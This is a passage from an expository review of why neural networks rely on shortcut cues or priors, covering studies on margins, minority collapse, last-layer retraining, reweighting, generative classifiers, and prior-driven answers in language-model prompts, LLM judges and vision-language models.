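Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when three conditions hold: exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training cases, there are many noise features for each exception, and the cue is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. In their simulation, they trained a linear classifier on 1,000 cases with 300 features, in which the cue was right 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes, its training loss was about one billionth, but it was right on only about 30% of new exceptions. The classifier had fewer weights than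 training cases, so this doesn't require an oversized model, but it does require noise features. The logistic model in the previous example had none, and it came to rely on its perfect feature.

The researchers also tested deep networks on Waterbirds, hair colour and toxic comments. Changing the loss to discourage large margins improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points on each. On hair colour, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, the loss stayed near 0.4 on both the ordinary cases and the exceptions, so the margins had not grown large.

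These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. One of the tested losses uses the same penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation, so its success supports both explanations equally. The proof covers only linear classifiers.

### Unequal clusters

In February 2026, Lim, Kim and Moon argued in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that margins can't be the whole explanation. They used the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. The network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

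One paper analyses a linear network and data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The patterns linked to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns a cue early if most cases share it. This agrees with other work on the order of learning, but the paper's new result is about the network after training.

Suppose the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at a distance m from the origin, and each has a spread of 1 in every direction. After training with squared error, a cluster that contains a share π of the data has a weight of

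πm / (1 + πm²).

If m is 3, a cluster with 95% of the cases gets 2.9 times the weight of one with 5%. If m is 10, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. The larger cluster therefore keeps a clear advantage only if the clusters are broad compared with the distances between them.

Lim and colleagues then showed that adding a strong penalty on large outputs to cross-entropy produces the same balance between the clusters as squared error. The larger cluster still dominates when the penalty keeps the margins small, so they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause.

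This is compatible with a second theorem by Puli and colleagues, which covers a task where one feature matches every label exactly. They prove that a linear classifier with equal margins on every training case uses only that feature. In the clustered data, every direction contains random variation, so no linear classifier can give all cases the same margin. The weights in the formula already minimize the squared error, so more training would not change them. The remaining imbalance comes from the loss and the limits of a linear model.

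To test more realistic networks, the researchers measured how closely different labels align with the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On both Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, labels based on the cue aligned more closely than the correct labels did. But the researchers had chosen the cue-based labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, which makes some agreement likely. They also acknowledge that the eigenvalues may be a poor guide to a feature's influence once training has converged.

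### Memorised exceptions

If small weights favour memorising a few exceptions, larger networks might rely on cues more, because they can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) by varying network size. They made each group count equally in the loss, so a rule that failed on blond men or on waterbirds on land would have a high loss.

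When classifying hair colour, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no errors in training but misclassified more than 60% of the worst test group. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a model with 90 features and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. In both cases, average test error fell as the models grew, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger model.

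Their explanation is that a large network can memorise the exceptions to any rule, and that training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions because this keeps the weights small. In one of their simulations, the cue matched the label in 90% of 3,000 training cases, leaving 300 exceptions. The intended features were noisy, and even the best use of them would misjudge about 16% of cases, or 476. Relying on the cue therefore required less memorising, and large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the cue matched the label only half the time, it had 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better than small ones in the worst group.

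The simulations and the two image datasets are more persuasive than the formal proof, which requires at least 2,000 ordinary cases for every exception. The researchers also found that larger networks did better on the worst group when ordinary cases were discarded until all groups were the same size, as expected from their explanation.

Network size is not the original cause, though. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that the result concerns training with extra weight on the small groups. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size. A small network then follows the cue because the exceptions contribute little to the average loss, and a large one can follow the cue and also memorise the exceptions. Li, Kumar and Pathak later found that replacing ResNet-50 with the much deeper ResNet-152 did not improve accuracy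 on Waterbirds.

The experiments on size therefore mainly explain why giving rare groups more weight stops working. This explanation holds exactly for a linear classifier that can fit every training case, because weighted and unweighted training approach the same max-margin solution.

Memorising could also explain the welfare-benefit networks' results. Hardly any training claimants failed on distance alone, and a network could have recognised those few by their irrelevant values. Memorising one claimant may require smaller changes to the weights than learning how distance and type of patient combine. Once a network had memorised these claimants, training would no longer push it towards the correct rule, but the test scores can't show whether this happened.

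### Rare labels that merge

When several labels are rare, a network may stop distinguishing between them. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, using a simplified model that keeps only the network's final layer. In this model, the features entering that layer can take any values as long as their average size stays within a limit, and the weights are limited in the same way.

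Each label has its own set of weights in the final layer, and these weights define a direction in feature space. If all labels are equally common, the best solution spaces these directions as far apart as possible. If some labels are R times as common as the others, the directions of the rare labels move closer together as R increases. Above a certain value of R they merge, and the network then gives all the rare labels equal probabilities, whatever the input. Fang and colleagues call this "minority collapse".

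The solution can last because learning to tell rare labels apart may barely lower the average loss, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose seven labels have 5,000 training images each and three have 5 each. Telling the three rare labels apart perfectly, instead of giving each a third of the probability, would lower the loss by ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on each of the 15 rare images. Averaged over all 35,015 images, the reduction is 0.00047 nats. With the weight decay that the researchers used in their main experiments, an increase of 1.9 in the sum of the squared weights would cancel this reduction.

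Fang and colleagues then found the collapse in two standard types of image network, trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. They also ran an experiment that kept each rare label at five or six images and added images only for the common labels. Accuracy on the rare labels still fell at an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, so a shortage of rare examples can't be the only reason. Longer training would not help either. A collapsed network can't classify the rare training images correctly, but it may still have the lowest possible total loss with this weight decay.

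Their theorem covers only the limit as R goes to infinity, and the finite threshold came from numerical solutions. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) later derived the exact threshold and argued that the effect of imbalance diminishes as the dataset grows. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proved that rare classes also merge in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar features. Under one common loss, they merge when a single class contains 92.92% of the data and the other classes share the rest equally.

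The collapse depends on how the loss is averaged. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the loss is averaged within each label first and then across labels, the best solution equally separates all labels that have training examples, however many each has. Labels with no training examples still merge.

Minority collapse requires at least two rare labels, so it can't explain failures on tasks with only two labels, such as Waterbirds. Fang and colleagues measured the angles between the weights of the final layer, so the features below it may still have distinguished the rare labels.

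## Whether the fault lies in the final layer

For each label, the final layer of a network only computes a weighted sum of the features in the representation and adds a bias. According to the fourth account, a network that ignores evidence has usually computed the features it needs, but the final layer's weights underuse them. Minority collapse, which occurs in these weights, is compatible with this account.

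An engineer can test whether the fault lies in the final layer by replacing that layer and training only the new one, on data in which the common answer or the cue no longer helps. The earlier layers don't change, so any improvement must come from information they already extracted.

### New final layers for rare labels

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, ran this test on ImageNet-LT, which has photographs in 1,000 categories with 5 to 1,280 training images each. They trained a standard image network as usual, then retrained the final layer, drawing every category equally often. The table shows percent accuracy on a test set with the same number of images in each category. Categories are grouped by their number of training images.

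| Training | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Categories balanced from the start | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary, then all layers retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, then final layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining only the final layer worked better than retraining the whole network. Balancing the categories from the start also produced worse features than ordinary sampling, so the imbalance seems to have harmed mainly the final layer.

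The researchers found a likely reason in the final layer, where each category has its own weight vector. Categories with more training images had longer vectors, which produce larger scores, so the classifier chose common categories too often in close decisions. Dividing each vector by a power of its length, with no further training, raised overall accuracy to 49.4%. The bias terms had so little effect that the researchers dropped them for this step, which agrees with the earlier finding that translation models store word frequencies outside their output biases.

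The statisticians would predict much of this gain. The network was trained on unbalanced data and tested on balanced data, so the preference for common categories that matched its training data no longer fit the test. Shortening the vectors removes that preference, much as logit adjustment does. The new final layer also left a large gap in accuracy, which was 27.0% on the rarest categories and 61.5% on the most common. The rarest categories had fewer than 20 images each, so either the features or the new weights could be causing the gap.

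Later researchers have mostly kept the two-stage recipe. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) reports that ordinary sampling is, surprisingly, the best way to learn features, and that readjusting the final layer afterward improves accuracy significantly. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) describes a weakness that another group found in the recipe. The features and the new final layer may not fit together well because they learn from different mixes of data.

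### New final layers for cues

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied the same idea to cues. They took a normally trained network and fitted a new final layer to held-out examples, with equal numbers from each combination of label and cue. The new layer was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They fitted it ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on hair colour in celebrity photographs.

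They also tested whether the network could recognise birds without retraining anything. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its expected background, so no waterbird appeared on land. It scored 38.4% in the worst group when the test mixed birds and backgrounds, but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey images. The network could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. On ordinary Waterbirds images, a label's score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the background mostly added to or subtracted from the score.

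This network had first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many birds, so it may have had good bird features from the start. For this reason, the researchers also used a small network without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed something harder to classify, either a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half always matched the label. When the top half always matched it too, the network used only the top half and scored 0% in the worst group.

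Even then, a logistic regression on the network's features could identify the bottom half with high accuracy if it showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars or trucks. When the top half was wrong in just 1% of training images, the regression identified all three kinds of bottom half nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. So the fourth account fails here only when the cue is perfect and far easier to learn than the intended feature. It also fails for the maze networks, which never computed whether the starting point connected to the centre, and Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier synthetic tasks in which networks did not represent some of the predictive features.

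The final layer also explains only part of image classifiers' bias toward texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new final layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Training only the final layer thus produced about a fifth of the increase that came from training the whole network.

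When retraining the final layer works, it shows which part of the model relies on the cue, but not why training produced that reliance. On Waterbirds, the original final layer suited its training data well. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 98.1%, compared with 94.2% for the retrained layer.

### The chest-drain study

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) left even the final layer unchanged. They trained a network to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a cue. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not.

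The researchers measured an AUC of 0.995 on the aligned set, in which the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and the others didn't. On the misaligned set, in which only the patients without a collapsed lung had drains, the AUC was 0.23. In both sets, the network usually gave a higher score to patients with drains than to patients without them.

They then adjusted the network's output separately for patients with and without a drain. For each group, they fitted a curve to the validation data, weighted as if half the patients in that group had a collapsed lung. The misaligned AUC rose to 0.73, and the aligned AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, although the paper's text describes both as rising.

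Suppose, for example, that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung. Converting both groups to a prevalence of 50% divides the odds by 3 in the first group and multiplies them by 3 in the second.

| Patient | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, collapsed lung | 90% | 75% |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | 70% | 44% |
| No drain, collapsed lung | 30% | 56% |
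| No drain, no collapsed lung | 10% | 25% |

Before the correction, the patient with a collapsed lung and no drain ranks below the patient with a drain and no collapsed lung. The correction puts these two patients in the right order without changing the order within either group. Both of the study's AUCs compare patients across the two groups, so shifting one group's scores relative to the other's can change the AUCs a great deal while leaving the ranking within each group essentially unchanged.

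Kina and Petersen conclude that the features were adequate and that the final layers were the main bottleneck. However, the correction used only the network's output, so the useful ranking had already passed through the final layers. If the output had contained no information about the lungs, equalizing the groups would have brought both scores to about 0.5.

The original scores are also roughly what a classifier would get by using the drain correctly. A drain was three times as common in patients with a collapsed lung, and its absence was three times as common in the others, so seeing a drain instead of none should multiply the odds of a collapsed lung by nine. Suppose a classifier combines this with lung evidence that gives an AUC of 0.73 within each group, and that its log-odds follow bell curves. Its AUC would be 0.99 on the aligned set and 0.12 on the misaligned set. The training data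 rewarded this use of the drain, so a misaligned score of 0.23 is not evidence of a defect in the final layer. The researchers describe the problem as calibration to each group's prevalence.

The method requires someone to know whether the patient has a drain each time the network makes a prediction. The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.59 to 0.87, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. The drain labels came from another network, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, although the researchers kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident.

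The correction also overshot in some cases. With frozen features from MedSigLIP, a pretrained medical image model, the misaligned AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 while the aligned AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76. If the groups differed only in prevalence, the two scores should have ended up about equal.

### Why reweighting fades

Instead of replacing the final layer, engineers can give rare cases more weight in the loss while the whole network trains. This often stops working in large networks, because once a network fits every training case almost perfectly, each case's loss is near zero and stays near zero even when multiplied by ten. The weights can change how fast the network learns each case, but they have little effect on the final trained network.

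Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, showed how re-weighting affects the speed of learning. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network could distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only by step 183. When they weighted each digit inversely to its frequency, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

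They explain this with a model in which every training image has its own freely adjustable features, and the final layer multiplies these features by its weights. As in the linear networks described earlier, the time needed to learn a distinction between labels is inversely proportional to its singular value. If the common labels have R times as many images as the rare ones, the distinction between two common labels has a singular value √R times as large as the distinction between two rare ones. When R = 10, the network learns it about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting each label by one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning times equal. With or without this weighting, training ends with exactly the same scores.

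Stopping training early therefore keeps a benefit that would later disappear. This fits the finding that group DRO on Waterbirds needed either early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. But the model contains only training images, so we can't conclude from it alone that early stopping improves accuracy on new images. That conclusion also requires assuming that networks later memorise the rare cases instead of learning what they have in common.

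The same reasoning explains why a new final layer should be trained on data the network has not seen. A memorised image is already easy to classify from its features, so it is of little use for fitting new weights. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples gave significantly better results than reused training examples.

### Comparing the remedies

Subsampling is the simplest alternative. The engineer discards training data until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains as usual. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their own method with subsampling and group DRO, using published results for the latter two. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

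| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Language inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | none |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| New final layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On Waterbirds, subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it comes within four points of the best method. With a pretrained network, removing the cue evidently matters more there than losing 95% of the data. On language inference, where subsampling gained only three points, the discarded examples seem to have been more valuable.

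These three methods change the data, the loss and the final layer respectively, and their results on the two image datasets are within four points of each other. Each method removes the advantage of relying on the cue, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence about the cause. Retraining the final layer is the most informative of the three because it holds the features fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a later study by Izmailov and others, which found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from group DRO. This suggests that group DRO helps largely by changing how the network weighs its features.

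All three methods in the table use group labels, but the new final layer had the advantage of being trained on validation examples that the other two methods used only to choose settings. Later researchers have reduced the need for group labels. Qiu and others, for example, retrain the final layer on withheld training examples and give more weight to those with a high loss.

### Eight images per group

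The published comparisons mostly had hundreds of examples from the smaller groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the methods under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the label 98% of the time. Each small group had eight training and two validation images. An exception was a set of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images.

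They first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset and then tried to correct it. The next table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, in percent. The last column is for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which one of the two researchers helped develop.

| Task | Uncorrected | New final layer | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
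| Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue images | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

Retraining the final layer raised the average by one point or less on two of the five tasks, and by six to ten points on the other three. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender used training images for this step instead of held-out ones. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved. On the follicles, the network had classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly, and retraining produced its largest gain. The comparison also disadvantaged group DRO, which normally trains a network from the start but here had to correct one that had already fitted its data.

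The first task is especially useful because the researchers wrote the labeling rule. The label depends on whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background. The uncorrected network relied almost entirely on the background, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining the final layer failed partly because earlier layers represent such simple features better. CFKD's result counts against this explanation, because CFKD also retrained only the final layer in this study.

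CFKD alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data under its original label. This creates many of the missing combinations, such as a dark square on an unexpected background. Training a new final layer with these images added raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. The network's features therefore already contained the square's brightness, and the simpler method lacked suitable data. This is strong evidence for the fourth account, though only on one easy task. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had more information than the other methods.

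The study gives little reason to trust any of the methods with so little data. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search over many settings will turn up models that scored well by luck. In one case, correcting the network at its first layer looked best on the validation images, but correcting it at the sixth gave the best test result. CFKD brought no improvement on a second version of the tissue task, where retraining the final layer did best.

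Group labels were another obstacle. The researchers tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network. They couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. In the other five, label accuracy was as low as 20% in one small group. Using these labels instead of the true ones lowered the average accuracy after retraining the final layer on the follicles from 82.7% to 76.1%.

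### Classifiers that model the inputs

Generative classifiers, which model the inputs for each label, need no group labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using information about the cue. They report worst-group accuracy, in percent, for models that include an ordinary classifier trained with equally common labels.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Toxic comments |
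|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary, labels balanced | 31.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 |
| Generative | 79.4 | 69.4 | 61.4 |

The ordinary classifier scored 32.2% on Waterbirds, far below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured with a pretrained network. Pretraining probably contributed a lot to the good bird features in their experiments.

On hair colour and toxic comments, most of the generative classifiers' advantage disappears once the ordinary classifier trains on balanced labels. The generative classifiers picked the label that made the input most probable, without allowing for how common that label was. This treats all labels as equally common, so it favours rare labels as logit adjustment does. Waterbirds is better evidence for the generative approach, because balancing the labels didn't help there at all.

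The researchers also tested whether learning to predict text helps simply by giving a network better features. They trained an ordinary classifier of toxic comments to predict the words as well as the label, and its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%. The benefit must therefore depend on how the classifier uses the text to choose a label.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared a generative network with 18,440 parameters and an ordinary one with 17,410 on simulated data in which a cue matched the correct label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower accuracy in the worst group than the ordinary one. As they added irrelevant features, its accuracy fell almost to chance, because it had to model those features too. The labels were equally common, so a preference for the more common label can't explain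 the result.

They also had a language model rewrite film reviews, mostly putting positive ones into Gen Z slang and negative ones into Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The two models differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison is less controlled than the simulation.

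Both groups studied toxic comments, but their results are hard to compare. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, which they describe as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. Its overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score was 0.833. A classifier that calls every comment harmless would get these figures if 88.6% of the comments were harmless. The model was almost certainly a majority predictor, so its 0% doesn't show whether it used demographic cues. Their larger generative models had accuracies of about 90% and worst-group accuracies of 27% to 37%, while the model of Li, Kumar and Pathak had 79.8% and 61.4%. A difference in how readily the models answer "toxic" could produce much of the gap in worst-group accuracy.

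The simulations give different results for a clearer reason. Li, Kumar and Pathak used linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to the inputs for each label. It relied very little on the cue when the intended feature varied little within each label. When they made that feature four times as variable, it did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary cases and on exceptions to the cue. Kasa and colleagues object that the method had an unfair advantage, since it has an exact solution when the data follow bell curves. Modelling the inputs can therefore help when the intended feature is consistent and the model suits the data, but it doesn't protect against such cues in general. It also takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to score each input once for every label, and image models of this kind need many passes for each score.

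### Probing networks that fail

A probe would test the fourth account more directly. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict the intended feature from a network's frozen representations. Probes are most useful on a network that fails a dedicated test on a task with a known rule, because the rule gives the feature's correct value for every input. The probe has to learn from cases in which the cue gives no information. The same probe should also be run on an untrained network, because even random representations can preserve a lot of the input.

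If the probe succeeds on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, training has taught the network a feature that its final layer underuses. If the probe fails on both, the fault lies further back. The probe succeeded on the trained network for the digits and clothing in the two-part images, and CFKD's recovery of the square's brightness was in effect the same result. For the cars and trucks, the probe failed on both networks when the cue was perfect.

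The welfare-benefit networks would be a harder and more informative case. Retraining them on claimants who failed a single condition taught them the distance rule, but it changed every layer, so it doesn't show where the fault was. An engineer could freeze the hidden layers of a network that ignores distance, retrain only its final layer on the single-failure cases, and repeat the distance test. A linear layer can't compute the distance condition from the raw inputs, because the hospital must be near for one type of patient and far for the other. A score close to the 97% that full training reached on 50,000 such cases would therefore mean that the hidden layers already computed the condition in a form the final layer could use. A score near 50% would mean that they hadn't.

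## Whether large pretrained models still answer from priors

The welfare-benefit networks had to learn the distance rule from a few thousand claims. A large pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and often from pictures, so it may have the features that a small dataset fails to teach. But it has also learned what is usually true, and it may answer from this expectation, called a prior, instead of using the input.

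The proposed causes imply different results for large pretrained models. If the problem is too few informative cases in small datasets, broad pretraining should largely fix it. If the problem is the training objective, it should persist, because language models also train on cross-entropy, which rewards predicting the usual next word. If the last layers underuse good features, a model may represent the right evidence and still give the usual answer.

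### The labels in a prompt

A language model can classify inputs without further training. The user puts a few labelled examples and a new input in the prompt, then compares the probabilities the model gives each label as the next word. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured whichever label was most frequent among the examples, as well as labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 also favoured some label words over others, predicting "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on texts about 14 equally common topics.

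To correct for GPT-3's bias toward certain answers, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new input with "N/A" and recorded the model's answer. With one positive and one negative example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided the model's probabilities for real inputs by its probabilities for "N/A". After this correction, a review with a 58% probability of being positive would be classified as negative, because 58% is below the 61.8% for "N/A".

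| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "N/A" | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Answer to the new review | 58% | 42% |
| Second row divided by first | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to 100% | 46% | 54% |

Dividing each label's probability by the probability the model gives it for an empty input changes the answer to "negative". With two labels, this has the same effect as raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%, so it is a form of logit adjustment that takes the label frequencies from the model's answer to an empty input. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For another prompt, the best threshold was 68%, which gave an accuracy of 94%, so GPT-3 had ranked those reviews well and only the threshold was wrong.

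### Newer language models

Models from 2024 to 2026 with up to 9 billion parameters still show a strong tendency to answer from priors. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models on 20 pairs of label words, alternating the two labels among the examples. For some pairs, all five models gave nearly every input the same label. They almost always answered "circle" when the labels were "circle" and "square", but they all did well with "strong" and "weak". For ten of the pairs, Guo and Yuan used the same sentences and changed only the label words.

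The examples in the prompt were balanced, so a majority answer among them can't explain the collapse. The model's preference between the two words with no examples in the prompt matched the direction of the collapse in 73% of cases, while word frequency in ordinary text predicted it no better than chance.

Guo and Yuan also tried to repair 45 collapsed conditions. The empty-input correction worked in 16. Subtracting the average log-odds over a batch of inputs restored an even split between the labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. The model's output still ranked the inputs usefully in those 36 conditions but not in the other nine, where no threshold could have helped. The batch method suits this test because the two labels were equally common. If 95% of the inputs had the same correct label, forcing an even split would create many errors.

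The empty input can mislead partly because "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, which pushes the model towards "entailment".

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested an extreme case of the majority effect by giving all eight examples the same label. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters then judged whether a description fitted a cat or a dog. When every example was labelled "cat", they got at most 12% of the dogs right. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. Answering "cat" to such a prompt is fairly reasonable, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the task always has the same answer. The effect also depended on the prompt format. In one instruction-tuned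 model, the usual chat format reduced the loss of accuracy to 18 points.

Liu argues that the models compute the correct answer and then override it. In a small Llama model, the middle layers ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, but the last layers did so for none. This test used only dogs, so a layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also score 100%. However, accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, which makes Liu's explanation plausible.

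### Models that judge other models

Developers often use a language model to judge whether another model's answers are correct, and they may include labelled examples in the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied these labels and had Llama 3.1 8B judge the same 200 answers to questions about videos each time. Human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last two columns are calculated from the judge's error counts.

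| Labels of the four examples | Accepted by the judge | Share of correct answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0% | 73% | 38% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0% | 94% | 76% |

Extra "yes" examples made the judge much more lenient, but extra "no" examples did not make it stricter, and the same pattern appeared on a second set of videos. The study used only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three "yes" labels also had a different mix of question types. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because judges with a single "yes" example also had acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher than judges with a single "no" example.

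Stronger judges have a related but milder weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and then swapped their order. The verdict changed in 32% of cases for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and in 12% to 15% for several stronger ones. Majority voting among copies of the same judge helped less than expected because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

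### Answers without the picture

Vision-language models take a picture and text as input, and the simplest test of whether they need the picture is to withhold it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 960 two-choice questions. Without the picture, the models scored 49% to 60%; guessing would score 50%. With the picture, the six models that encode image and text separately scored 57% to 64%, and the 14 that process them together scored 66% to 94%. The best was Gemini 3.8 Flash at 93.5%. People who read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked scored 81.0%.

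Gemini 3.8 Flash beat guessing by 43.5 points, and at most 10 of those could have come from the question alone. This is good evidence that broad pretraining can supply what the older question-answering models lacked. Detail in the picture also mattered. Cutting the image tokens given to a Qwen2.5 model from 1,280 to 16 lowered its accuracy from 88% to 76%.

*MIRAGE* (2026) gives a much less favourable view. For every model and benchmark it tested, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. But this comparison counts lucky guesses as evidence against the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail it on HumanVQA, where it scored at least 49% without the picture, so the picture added at most 44.5 points. *MIRAGE* also describes a small text-only model that beat leading multimodal models and human radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark, which shows that the benchmark's questions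 reveal many of the answers.

As with the hypothesis-only baselines, a model that answers correctly without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the picture and see whether the answer changes.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In one version, that patient had the same label for the finding in question, and in the other, the opposite label. The percentages in the table are out of the answers each model originally got right.

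| Model | Unchanged with no image | Changed after a same-label swap | Changed after an opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

Qwen3-VL-32B could reproduce nearly two thirds of its correct answers without an X-ray. It clearly used the images, because it changed nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray had a different correct answer, but it should have changed all of them. Mistral-Small-4-119B, the largest of the three models, changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, so its responses to the image had almost nothing to do with the finding.

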